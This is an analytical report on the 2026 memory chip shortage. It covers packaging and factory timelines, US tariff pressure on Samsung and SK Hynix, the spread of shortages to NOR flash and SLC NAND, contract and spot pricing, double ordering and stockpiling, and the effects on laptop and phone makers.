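Reuters reported that Kwak expects the site to eventually have an annual capacity of hundreds of thousands of wafers. The plant only does packaging, so this must mean wafers it receives from elsewhere. Treating them as new output would count them twice, once in South Korea and once in Indiana.

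More packaging capacity could make ordinary DRAM scarcer. If a shortage of packaging lines is limiting HBM production, new lines, including those at P&T7, SK Hynix's new packaging plant in Cheongju, will let the company move more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

The Indiana project does not include wafer production, but it will still take more than five years to go from announcement to volume output. SK Hynix announced it in April 2024, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility*. The US government has supported it with $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans.

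### Pressure to build in America

The US government also wants Samsung and SK Hynix to make memory wafers in America. In January 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said memory makers could build there or pay a 100% tariff. By July the two companies were under renewed pressure, according to *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026).

In early September, Lutnick said a broad semiconductor tariff was coming that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026) describes this as a warning to Samsung and SK Hynix. The two companies' investments were also part of wider talks between the United States and South Korea (Wang, 2026, *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans*).

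Chey said in August that SK Hynix was willing to build an American memory factory but had not found a site with enough water, power, land and nearby suppliers. Counterpoint Research estimates that a chip factory costs about twice as much in the United States as in South Korea.

A tariff could make building in America more attractive, but it could not add much memory before 2030. If SK Hynix approved an American factory in early 2027, the factory would start producing in 2030 at the earliest, based on Chey's minimum of three years. Micron's New York factory is due to produce significant amounts of DRAM by then, around five years later than originally planned. As Parekh pointed out, American companies and consumers who have to import memory would pay the tariff until new American factories open.

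#### What became of the tariffs

By early December the US had still not imposed the broad tariff it had threatened on memory. In late November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed a 15% tariff on South Korean goods and said it could rise to 25%, according to *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026). The USTR argued that government support was creating too much manufacturing capacity in several industries, including semiconductors.

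Its proposal nevertheless leaves out chips because they fall under Section 232, a separate law that allows tariffs on national security grounds (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*). Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, treats the proposal as added pressure on the two chipmakers. It may add political pressure, but the proposed duties would not apply to their memory chips.

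On 4 December President Trump went further and warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. He did not give a rate for memory.

*美 "삼성·SK하이닉스 D램 지배력, 정부 지원 결과"…호남 반도체 증설 정조준* (이, 2026) reported that the USTR objected in particular to a planned group of four factories in Honam, in southwestern South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won for the project. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, replied that the problem was a shortage of chips. He was right about 2026, but the USTR was worried about a future glut, and current prices cannot show whether there will be one.

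#### The cancelled New York factories

American export controls also led Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, to drop a plan to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. Solidigm had hoped to pay for them partly with NAND sales from an expanded factory in Dalian, China, but SK Hynix could not get American export licences for the additional equipment it wanted to send there.

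The US government was trying to bring memory production home, but in this case its effort to limit chipmaking in China got in the way. The plants would have come too late to ease the shortage in 2027, but their cancellation removes a possible source of NAND for later years.

#### Intervention by other governments

South Korea's government has probably done more to speed up supply. It relaxed its floor-area limits for strategic industries, which let SK Hynix plan more cleanroom space at Yongin. It also asked Samsung to build P5 and P5 Fab 2 in parallel, according to Korean reports TrendForce cites.

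Chey warned in July that governments might intervene over who receives memory chips. He said foreign governments had begun to treat access to memory as a matter of economic security and would "start pressuring other governments soon", Moon reported. He used the warning to argue for faster expansion, which is also in SK Hynix's interest. American pressure so far has mainly concerned where companies build factories. If governments demanded deliveries, they could redirect chips from one country's buyers to another's, but the total supply would stay the same until new factories opened.

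### What can arrive before 2028

Chey also said in July that "no company has meaningful new capacity coming online next year". This is slightly too strong, because M15X should run at full capacity throughout 2027 and the first Yongin cleanroom could contribute some output in the second half of the year. However, M15X makes DRAM for HBM, so it will do little directly for PC makers.

Micron's first new Idaho factory and the Tongluo factory should both start production in mid-2027. Processing and customer tests then take several months, so only small volumes are likely to reach buyers before 2028.

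Samsung will have to get nearly all its extra output for 2027 from its existing factories, since P5 is unlikely to add much before 2028 even if it stays six months ahead of schedule. The second Yongin factory, M17, Hiroshima, the second Idaho factory, Singapore and New York will all come too late for 2027. Chinese makers are expanding too, but they still have a small share of the DRAM market.

Most of the additional memory in 2027 will therefore come from denser processes, better yields and tools installed in existing buildings. Micron expects the industry's total output in bits to grow by slightly more than 20% that year. More factories will be open in 2028, but Micron expects about the same growth, partly because HBM will use more wafers.

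## How the shortage spread to NOR flash and SLC NAND

Average contract prices for NOR flash and SLC NAND more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Contract Prices Surged More Than 100% in 1H26* (2026), even though AI accelerators barely use either chip. The largest makers' new factories are mainly for DRAM and high-capacity NAND, so they will do little to help buyers of NOR flash and SLC NAND.

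TrendForce said the shortage spread because large makers prioritized HBM and advanced NAND, which squeezed older production lines. That explanation is incomplete for NOR flash, because its main suppliers, Winbond, GigaDevice and Macronix, don't make HBM. Large makers stopped making older kinds of NAND, and Macronix moved some of its NOR production to NAND to fill the gap, just as demand for NOR in AI servers began to rise.

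### Samsung and Kioxia give up older NAND

Older NAND chips, called 2D NAND, have a single flat layer of cells, while newer ones stack hundreds of layers. SLC NAND is mostly 2D, as is much MLC (multi-level cell) NAND, which stores two bits per cell. In March 2026 Samsung began closing its last 2D NAND line, in Hwaseong, and converting it to its advanced 1c DRAM process, according to TweakTown's *MLC NAND prices have tripled*. The line could process 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. On 31 March Kioxia told customers that it would gradually stop making 2D NAND too, and gave them until the end of September to place their last orders.

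The Samsung conversion is strong evidence that demand for DRAM took capacity from old flash. Samsung might have closed such an old line within a few years anyway, but high DRAM prices probably determined the timing. Samsung's end-of-life notice covered MLC, though, and the evidence for SLC is less specific. TrendForce reported that several international suppliers, which it did not name, had gradually stopped making low-capacity products. It also found that demand for most SLC products was growing only modestly, so the SLC shortage seems to come mainly from shrinking supply.

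Older DRAM is in a similar position. According to Altium's *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, many industrial designs still use DDR3 or early DDR4, which are no longer central to the makers' plans. On 2 July, Morgan Stanley put the third-quarter price rise for DDR3 and DDR4 at 30–40%, 杨 reported. By 16 August, its estimate for DDR4 was about 50%, 謝 (2026) wrote in *舊世代記憶體的漲價循環*.

### Macronix moves NOR capacity to NAND

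TrendForce found that by January 2026 Macronix had cut part of its NOR capacity to make more MLC NAND (Evertiq, *MLC NAND flash capacity set to fall sharply*, 2026). In the third quarter, Macronix's NOR revenue rose 21% on the previous quarter, and NAND overtook NOR as its largest source of revenue (黃, *前三季賺逾一股本！旺宏第三季EPS 5.52元創新高 NAND營收占比超車NOR*, 2026). Yet its index of shipped NOR capacity fell by about 12%. Its chairman, Miin Wu, told investors on 27 October that the company had moved production to NAND and that demand for NOR was not weakening (黃, 2026).

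If revenue rises 21% in three months while the bits shipped fall 12%, revenue per bit rises about 38% (1.21 ÷ 0.88 = 1.375). Part of that could come from selling a different mix of chips, but most of it is probably from higher prices.

NAND had become even more attractive. Macronix sells much of its NAND as eMMC, a package that combines NAND with a controller and is used as the main storage in many inexpensive devices. Its eMMC revenue was almost 24 times that of a year earlier, and the company's gross margin had risen from 13.5% to 70.5%.

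Macronix plans to spend NT$37.8 billion on new capacity, mainly for NAND and eMMC. Because equipment takes so long to arrive, the first part should start volume production in the second half of 2027 and the rest perhaps in 2028. The company has no plan to increase total NOR capacity. Blocks and Files (2026) reported in February that its NAND expansion had already delayed a stacked, higher-capacity version of NOR by two years.

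Winbond also makes both NOR and DRAM, whose price was rising faster. Morgan Stanley assumed that Winbond's average price would rise 153% in 2026 for NOR and 284% for DRAM. Winbond still increased its NOR output in bits the most of the three main suppliers, mostly through denser processes, according to TrendForce findings in 蘇 (2026), *NOR Flash缺貨延燒！高容量價格恐再漲110% 最大推手是它們*. GigaDevice moved some production to foundries outside China, which held back its output in the first half of the year, but its output recovered in the second half.

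The industry's total NOR output therefore still grew a little in 2026. Macronix's decision made the shortage worse, but prices would not have doubled if demand had not also grown.

### NOR flash in AI servers

TrendForce estimated in September that an AI server contains three to five times as much NOR flash as an ordinary server. One reason is that AI servers have many retimers, small chips that clean up and resend fast signals as they weaken across a circuit board. Each retimer has to load its code from a separate NOR chip when the server starts.

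If an ordinary server uses one unit of NOR and an AI server uses four, then raising the number of AI servers from 10 in every 100 to 15 would increase the NOR needed from 130 units to 145, or about 12%. Data centres are also adding servers of both kinds, which raises demand further, but servers are only part of the NOR market. AI servers could plausibly cause a shortage when supply is barely growing, though they are unlikely to be the only cause.

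There is some direct evidence that data centres took chips from other buyers. Macronix said it had given data-centre customers priority for part of its capacity, which crowded out other uses. In June, Winbond's NOR flash reportedly entered Nvidia's supply chain for the first time, for the Vera Rubin platform (Han, 2026, *Winbond NOR flash reportedly enters Nvidia supply chain*).

The crowding out was uneven. Macronix's NOR revenue from industrial, medical and aerospace customers rose 48% in the third quarter, more than its revenue from any other group. If those customers paid the average price increase of about 38%, they received around 8% more memory than in the second quarter, and the cuts fell on other customers, such as makers of consumer electronics. They may instead have faced a larger price increase than the average.

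Demand also grew outside data centres. Driver-assistance systems and digital dashboards need more start-up code as they become more complex. Devices that run small AI models themselves also need more, and TrendForce reported that their code had grown several-fold from tens of megabytes. Satellites and their ground antennas use NOR as well.

### Buyers build up stocks

In the second quarter of 2026, industrial, car and network equipment companies began rebuilding their stocks of SLC NAND in what TrendForce described as a wave of precautionary buying. TrendForce published no figures for these stocks, so it's hard to tell how much of the price rise the restocking caused. But with underlying demand growing only modestly, restocking probably mattered more for SLC than for NOR.

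End-of-life notices force some buyers to stock up. Suppose a company uses 100,000 Kioxia chips a year in a car control unit and has to keep making and repairing the unit for eight more years. Unless it can redesign the unit, it has to order 800,000 chips before the deadline for final orders. The company needs all of them, but it places eight years of orders at once and then stops buying that chip.

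### Prices and undersupply in September 2026

On 18 September, *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a "severe undersupply" of both types of chip. Two days earlier, TrendForce forecast that NOR supply and demand would stay out of balance for the rest of the year, with no quick way to close the gap in medium- and high-capacity chips. Its published findings describe the gap through prices and do not give its size as a percentage.

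In July, Morgan Stanley forecast that total NAND supply would fall 15% short of demand in 2026 and 9% short in 2027. Little can be inferred about SLC from those figures, because it is a very small part of all NAND.

The table gives the price estimates. Chipmakers state NOR capacity in megabits (Mb), and 256 Mb is 32 megabytes.

| Product | Forecaster | Rise in first half of 2026 | Forecast for second half of 2026 |
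|---|---|---|---|
| NOR, 256 Mb and above | TrendForce, September | 100–120% (all NOR) | 90–110% |
| NOR, 128 Mb and below | TrendForce, September | 100–120% (all NOR) | 10–20% in fourth quarter |
| NOR | Morgan Stanley, August | – | 30–40% in third quarter, then a further rise |
| SLC NAND | TrendForce, June | 130–150% | 70–75% |
| SLC NAND | Morgan Stanley, August | – | More than 50% in each quarter |

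On TrendForce's figures, a high-capacity NOR chip that cost $1 at the end of 2025 would cost $3.80 to $4.60 a year later. An SLC NAND chip would rise from $1 to $3.90–$4.40, or to more than $5 if Morgan Stanley is right about the second half. In June, TrendForce had forecast a smaller second-half rise for high-capacity NOR, of 60–65% or more. The later figure looks realistic because a 90% rise over two quarters is about 38% per quarter, which is what Macronix's third-quarter results imply.

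Smaller NOR chips were already becoming easier to get. In July the Chinese supplier Giantec still raised all its NOR prices by 25%, even on undelivered orders, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese NOR Flash supplier Giantec raises prices 25%* (2026). By September new Chinese capacity was slowing price rises for consumer products, and TrendForce expected prices to settle at a high level. Makers of home routers, which need only a few megabytes, would benefit much sooner than makers of car dashboards.

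*Macronix sees new memory strategy emerging within 6 months* (Han, 2026) reports that in early November Wu forecast that the memory shortage would continue through 2030 and that prices were unlikely to weaken. His date matches SK Hynix's, but like SK Hynix, he sells memory. Morgan Stanley, which recommended Macronix's shares, assumed that Macronix's NOR prices would stop rising in 2028, at about 2.7 times their 2025 level. The bank also gave more weight to its pessimistic scenarios for these companies, to reflect greater volatility in the memory industry. In his summary of the bank's report, 謝 added his own caution that the barriers to making older memory are relatively low, so makers can expand supply again and prices can fall as fast as they rose.

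### A two-dollar chip in a $50,000 scanner

The buyers include makers of cars, routers, factory controls, medical imaging machines, network switches and aircraft electronics. Communications equipment accounts for 52% of Macronix's NAND revenue. Wu says Macronix is also the world's largest supplier of flash memory for medical equipment.

For many of these buyers, the chip is a tiny part of the product's cost. Suppose a $50,000 ultrasound scanner needs one NOR chip to start up, and the chip's price rises from $2 in 2025 to $8 at the end of 2026. The extra $6 is about 0.01% of the scanner's price, so the manufacturer has no reason to build fewer scanners.

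Suppose the manufacturer needs 1,000 chips for the quarter and its supplier delivers 800. It can't finish 200 scanners, so a shortage of $1,600 worth of chips delays $10 million of sales. The manufacturer would be willing to pay $100 for each missing chip, or only $20,000 in total. But if the chip factories are full, it can get those chips only by outbidding another company, whose product may be just as expensive.

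NOR prices rose so much partly because scanner and car makers hardly reduce their orders when a $2 chip becomes an $8 chip. A small shortfall can therefore push the price up a long way. PC and phone makers, by contrast, bought less DRAM when it became expensive, because memory is a large part of what their products cost. Suppliers may also ration chips instead of selling to the highest bidder. TrendForce reported longer delivery times and rationing of NOR in the first half of 2026, but did not report that any assembly lines had stopped.

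### Why these buyers can't switch quickly

NOR chips from different makers often come in the same package and respond to the same basic commands, so a replacement may fit the existing circuit board. But it can differ in timing, voltage, security features or how it protects data from being overwritten, so engineers have to check the start-up code against the new chip and sometimes rewrite it.

They then have to qualify the chip, which means showing that it works reliably in the finished product. The car industry's standard chip tests, AEC-Q100, include running samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The car maker usually also tests the complete control unit. A medical equipment maker has to document the change and may need a regulator's approval. TrendForce gave product validation and the work of designing a chip into a customer's system as two reasons new NOR capacity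 does not immediately become usable supply.

Long product lives make a redesign less attractive. A phone maker can choose different memory for next year's model, but a factory controller may stay in production for ten years or more, and its manufacturer would have to retest a product it designed long ago to change the memory. Such buyers want suppliers to guarantee that a chip will remain available. In Business Phoenix's *What Happens when Memory Can’t Keep Up* reports that some companies outside the AI market were hearing that suppliers could not guarantee long-term commitments.

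Buyers also have few suppliers to choose from. Winbond and GigaDevice have the largest shares of the NOR market, and neither can quickly replace everything that Macronix has stopped making. Much of the new Chinese supply is in lower-capacity chips, which can't hold the code for an advanced dashboard. Aerospace companies have even fewer options because their chips must withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, an area where Taiwanese and American makers have the advantage. Wu said that Macronix could not meet all the demand for MLC and SLC NAND that Samsung and Kioxia were leaving behind, and that customers would look for other sources.

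Some buyers may eventually move to TLC (triple-level cell) NAND, which stores three bits per cell and remains in mass production. TrendForce warned in January that improved TLC products could replace MLC in some uses and push MLC prices down. Switching to TLC would help companies designing their next product, but those with an approved design would have to requalify it.

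## Contract prices, spot prices and panic buying

A manufacturer whose supplier can't deliver enough memory can look for more on the open market, where the price is usually different. In late November 2026 an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost about $43 for immediate delivery, while large PC makers were probably paying around $30 under contract.

### How memory is sold

Memory makers sell most of their output directly to large customers, such as PC makers and cloud companies, at contract prices that usually hold for a month or a quarter. Because many DRAM contracts are quarterly, prices tend to jump in January, April, July and October. Jeong reports in *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'* that the price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose 5% in January 2021, 27% in April and 8% in July, and stayed level in the other months through August.

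The two sides also agree on quantities. TrendForce found that memory makers delivered agreed volumes to PC makers and module makers each quarter during 2026 (reported in 蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

Contract talks can continue into the quarter they cover. At the end of July, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026) described a stalemate: PC makers resisted steep increases, and memory makers would not concede because they expected to have much less PC memory to sell. Some third-quarter prices were therefore still unsettled in August.

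Several American cloud companies have multi-year agreements that limit how much suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). The average contract price can therefore rise more slowly than the price a new customer would pay.

Smaller buyers depend on module makers and distributors. Module makers buy DRAM chips and NAND wafers, turn them into memory modules and SSDs, and sell these to shops and small PC makers. Distributors buy chips in bulk and resell them to companies that order too little to get their own contract. Both also trade on the spot market, selling what they don't need and buying what they lack, for immediate delivery at that day's price.

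Some companies have to look even further for chips. Pritchard (2026) reported on 27 November, in *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*, that Purism, a small American maker of phones and computers, had bought chips on eBay, sometimes as few as five at a time.

### Why spot and contract prices move apart

Cloud companies have the most influence on contract prices, while the spot market depends more on demand for consumer PCs and upgrades. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that in mid-September 2025 cloud companies' orders were pushing up contract prices for server DRAM, even though consumer demand was subdued and few chips were sold on the spot market. In July 2026, TrendForce again reported a split between the two markets, with contract prices rising while spot buyers held off because they were reluctant to pay more.

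Spot and contract prices can also move in opposite directions, because spot prices change daily and contract prices change only every month or quarter. Suppose a chip costs $20 under contract and $40 on the spot market. If the spot price falls 15% over the quarter, to $34, the memory maker can still raise the next contract price by 15%, to $23, because its customers would have to pay far more on the spot market.

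A falling spot price is weak evidence that a shortage is ending while it remains well above the contract price. If it fell below the contract price, buyers would have a reason to take as little as their contracts allowed and buy the rest on the spot market.

DRAM was still far from that point on 27 November 2026. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reported that the spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had fallen 0.95% since the previous trading day, to $42.71, and that of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip 0.71%, to $60.33. The contract price of the DDR4 chip was $25 in August. If it then rose by the 13–18% that TrendForce gave for PC DRAM in the fourth quarter, it would have reached $28 to $30, and the spot price would still have been more than 40% higher.

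### Prices from mid-2025 to November 2026

The contract price reached $25 in August 2026, 4.4 times the price a year earlier, according to Edaily's *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (2026). The same chip therefore cost about $5.70 in August 2025.

Most of the rise came in the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The table shows TrendForce's forecasts and estimates of how much contract prices rose from one quarter to the next. Conventional DRAM means all DRAM except HBM.

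| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, earlier forecast | Conventional DRAM, later figure | NAND, earlier forecast | NAND, later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 45–50% | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 33–38% | 55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | 70–75% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% | 10–15% | – |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 10–15% | 15–20% | 8–13% |

TrendForce badly underestimated the rise in DRAM prices at first. On 29 October 2025, a month into the fourth quarter, it raised its forecast for that quarter to only 18–23%. By late November the figure was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's first-quarter forecast was also too low, and on 2 February its *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised it to 90–95%.

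Server DRAM led the rise in contract prices. Its price was set to go up 43–48% in the last quarter of 2025, far more than the price of PC DRAM, according to the TrendForce report sold by GII Research. In the second quarter of 2026, DRAM makers raised the prices of products that had lagged behind, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). For the third quarter, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise 13–18% and PC DRAM prices to rise slightly more.

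By July, PC and phone makers were close to the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). On 7 July, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that memory suppliers were signalling price increases of about 30%. After the quarter ended, TrendForce still estimated the increase for conventional DRAM at 13–18%, so suppliers seem to have got about half of what they asked for. The research firm Sigmaintell also saw price rises slow markedly, with some products going up by less than 10%, according to Eastmoney's *机构统计存储芯片第三季度价格涨幅明显收窄 部分环比涨幅在10%以内* (2026).

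Conventional DRAM cost 5.3 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, based on the middle of each range. That fits reasonably well with the nearly fivefold rise in the makers' DRAM revenue, because that revenue included HBM, which had become cheaper.

#### September 2026

Contract prices for both DRAM and NAND set records in September but rose less than in August, according to Edaily's *D램·낸드 가격 9월에도 사상 최고…상승 속도는 주춤* (2026). August was NAND's twentieth consecutive month of increases. The retail figures in the table, from Burke and colleagues, are changes since September 2025.

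| Product | Type of price | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | Contract | Record, above August's $25 |
| NAND flash | Contract | Record |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | Spot, 21 September | $24.80 |
| 32 GB of DDR5 | Retail | Up 363% |
| 32 GB of DDR4 | Retail | Up 294% |
| 2 TB SSD, NVMe (faster type) | Retail | Up 137% |
| 2 TB SSD, SATA (older type) | Retail | Up 183% |

The DDR5 spot price is hard to reconcile with the $60.33 that 권 gives for late November. If both figures describe the same grade of chip, the price rose 143% in about two months. Some of that rise is probably real, since Wang (2026) had already reported a doubling on 3 November in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*. Spot trading had also been thin all summer, and in a thin market a few desperate buyers can move the price a lot. But contract prices rose by only about a tenth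 over the same period, and the two spot prices may come from different price series.

#### The fourth quarter

On 2 October TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter and NAND prices 15–20%. It expected price rises to speed up only for large-capacity data-centre SSDs, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). EconoTimes reported that TrendForce repeated the DRAM forecast on 18 November.

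By 5 November, NAND suppliers were saying that demand remained but prices could no longer rise (Han, 2026, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*). Later that month, TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth-quarter NAND price increase to 8–13% and predicted a fall of up to 5% in early 2027. On the spot market, 512-gigabit NAND averaged $13.79 apiece on 23 November, 3.2% less than at the previous count.

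This was the only downward revision among the forecasts in the table. A year earlier, buyers had needed, or at least ordered, more than TrendForce expected, but in NAND they were now ordering less.

### How double ordering inflates demand

Orders can rise much faster than use. Suppose a PC maker needs 100 units of memory but expects only half of any order to arrive, so it orders 200. If it is right, it gets the 100 it needs, but the supplier has recorded twice as much demand. The buyer could also order 100 units from each of two suppliers and cancel the slower order. Both suppliers would then count the same 100 units as demand.

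A small shortage is enough to start panic buying. In the next example, buyers need a total of 100 units a month and the factories can make 90. Each month, the buyers check what share of their last order arrived and increase the next one to make up for the shortfall.

| Month | Units ordered | Units delivered | Share of orders delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 111 | 90 | 81% |
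| 3 | 123 | 90 | 73% |
| 4 | 137 | 90 | 66% |
| 8 | 209 | 90 | 43% |

After eight months, suppliers can fill less than half of orders, although supply is still only 10 units short of what buyers use. Ordering more does not help buyers as a group, because it adds no chips. But a buyer that kept ordering 100 units while the others ordered 209 would get only 43.

Orders shrink again when supply improves. If the factories raise output to 110 units, deliveries exceed use and buyers no longer need to inflate their orders. If they have also stockpiled 30 units and use those first, they need only 70 new ones that month. Orders then fall by two-thirds, from 209 to 70, while people buy as many PCs as before.

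Rising prices encourage early buying even if every order arrives in full. A company that expects memory to cost 15% more next quarter, and can borrow at 2% a quarter, saves about 13% by buying now. Once buyers expect prices to level off, they lose this reason to hold stock, so a pause in price rises can itself reduce orders.

### Which figures could reveal it

Order books can't separate real need from double ordering, because both look the same to the supplier. Other figures can:

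- Buyers' stocks, measured in weeks of use. If they grow while sales of the finished products fall, buyers are taking more than they use.
- Cancelled or postponed orders. A wave of them just as deliveries improve suggests that many orders were precautionary.
- Fill rates, or the share of each order that arrives. These need to be read together with stocks, since a fill rate of 50% can mean a severe shortage or orders twice as large as necessary.

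Memory makers and their customers rarely publish all three, so the evidence for 2026 is patchy, but fill rates were low in some places. SK Hynix could supply less than half of the HBM its customers wanted, and Wang reported that a Japanese electronics distributor had stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones. The distributor was giving up sales, so its shortage was probably real, though its existing customers may have been asking for more than they needed.

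Stocks and cancellations point to precautionary buying in NAND. 권 reported that Chinese cloud companies sharply reduced their 2027 orders for data-centre SSDs because they had large stocks, could not get enough AI processors and were slow to earn money from AI. SSDs bought for servers that lack processors go unused even if the buyer did not mean to stockpile them. According to an earlier article by 권, the cuts began in the middle of the fourth quarter and were larger than the extra orders from North American companies.

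Some Chinese companies also cut DRAM orders that were not covered by long-term agreements, but North American companies quickly bought the chips, so supply stayed tight. This makes it less likely that double ordering explains most of the DRAM shortage, although the new buyers may have been adding to their stocks.

### When system builders panicked

Reports of panic buying by PC makers date mainly from November 2025. Han and Li's *Memory panic buying grips tech industry as shortage extends to 2027* reported that month that brands and system builders such as Asus and MSI were aggressively stocking up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Asus, MSI, other manufacturers panic-buying RAM stocks*, Asus had enough memory for two months, counting chips already inside finished products, which would last until the end of the year but not much longer.

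The rush was foreseeable. Two months earlier, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Sep. 2025* (2025) had noted that PC makers held little stock and might buy more in the fourth quarter to guard against further price rises. This was sensible for each company, because a PC maker that waited until the first quarter of 2026 would have paid nearly twice as much.

In September 2026 PC makers were still stockpiling, aiming for more than ten weeks of stock. "Panic" is a less accurate word for this buying, though, because over the summer they had argued about prices for weeks rather than pay what sellers asked. On 5 August TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that spot trading was limited because buyers and sellers could not agree on a price.

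Buyers were also planning much further ahead. In July PC brands rushed to order memory from the Chinese maker CXMT, whose shipments were reportedly booked until the end of 2027 (Lee, 2026, *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory*). In October TrendForce found that PC makers were still actively buying DRAM because they expected supply to remain tight in 2027, when memory makers might set aside less for PCs.

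PC makers were hoarding DRAM because they feared they would not be able to get it, but they were running down their stocks of NAND storage. They had built up stocks of finished machines in the first half of the year and needed only small quantities of SSDs to fill gaps, so suppliers became more flexible on price.

### Laptop and desktop prices

The best-documented laptop price rise of September 2026 was at Schenker, a German company that sells laptops under the XMG brand. *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026) reported on 25 September that, according to Schenker, DDR5 laptop modules cost about six times as much as a year earlier. The company warned customers that DRAM and NAND would stay scarce through 2027 and beyond. Other components were also getting more expensive, according to TechRadar's *This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs*, so cheaper memory alone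 might not fully reverse the rise in laptop prices.

If a $1,500 laptop contained $100 of memory in 2025, a sixfold price rise would bring the cost of that memory to $600 in 2026. The laptop's maker would have to charge $2,000, a third more, just to recover the extra cost. A small company like Schenker is less able than Dell or HP to negotiate with suppliers or wait for prices to fall.

Pritchard reported that Framework, an American maker of laptops designed for easy repair, raised the prices of some of its DDR5 modules in November. Framework also sells the modules separately, so buyers of its computers can see the cost of memory directly.

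Larger brands had other ways to pass on the cost. Some cut the storage in their mainstream models, so a customer might pay last year's price for a laptop with a smaller SSD. Others concentrated on expensive machines. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reported in early September that PC makers were selling fewer computers but earning more by selling costlier ones. The shortage therefore had some benefit for these companies, at least while enough customers could afford the more expensive models.

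People who build or upgrade their own desktops had no such protection. At the average increase Burke and colleagues found, 32 GB of DDR5 that cost $100 in September 2025 would have cost $463 a year later. The price of some workstation memory rose even more. The team had bought 128 GB of server-grade DDR5 for $1,060 in 2024, and in September 2026 a third-party seller was asking $6,800 for a similar set.

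Laptop prices lag memory prices because manufacturers buy memory months before the laptops containing it go on sale. TrendForce expected laptops made with the more expensive memory to reach the market in the fourth quarter of 2026 and hurt sales. Laptop prices could therefore keep rising in early 2027 even if contract prices stopped rising in December.

### How much of the demand was use

PC makers were actively buying memory while selling far fewer PCs. Worldwide PC shipments fell more than 20% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. TrendForce expected notebook shipments to fall another 9% in the fourth quarter, after a 14% drop in the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026).

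Part of the increase in stocks, measured in weeks of supply, may have come from lower sales rather than extra buying. A PC maker that uses 100 units of memory a week and holds 800 has eight weeks of stock. If its sales fall by a fifth, it uses 80 units a week, and the same 800 units last ten weeks.

If it also kept buying as before, it would buy 1,300 units over a 13-week quarter and use 1,040, adding the other 260, a fifth of its purchases, to its stock. For the PC industry as a whole, a fifth is probably near the upper end, because some of the volumes agreed for 2026 may already have allowed for weaker sales.

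If PCs took 15% of all DRAM bits, PC makers' stockpiling would account for at most 3% of total deliveries. The industry shipped only about 4% more bits than a year earlier, so the stockpiling could have absorbed most of that growth. It could also have raised prices noticeably, since server buyers hardly reduced their orders when DRAM became more expensive.

Stockpiling by cloud companies is much harder to estimate, and it matters more because servers use a larger share of DRAM. North American companies quickly took over the cancelled Chinese orders, which suggests that they had servers to fill, so most of the DRAM delivered in the autumn of 2026 was probably for use within a few months. The stockpiled share of NAND was probably larger, given how quickly prices weakened once one group of customers cut back. For both DRAM and NAND, orders exceeded actual use by more than deliveries did, because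 buyers can order more chips than factories can make.

Buyers who have stockpiled memory will order less later. A PC maker that cut its stock from ten weeks to six could skip four weeks of purchases, reducing its orders for one quarter by almost a third without selling any fewer PCs. In August 2021, TrendForce observed that PC makers' DRAM stocks were very high. Shortly afterwards, prices began a two-year fall that ended in late 2023, though weak sales of electronics also contributed.

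## How phone makers and small device makers responded

While PC makers were stockpiling memory in 2026, many phone makers were dropping their cheapest models. Memory now cost more than all the other parts of a cheap phone combined. Small companies also could not be sure of getting chips, even if they were willing to pay.

### What memory adds to the cost of a phone

A phone's bill of materials is the total cost of its components, including DRAM and NAND flash. It doesn't include other costs, such as assembly, shipping and the shop's margin.

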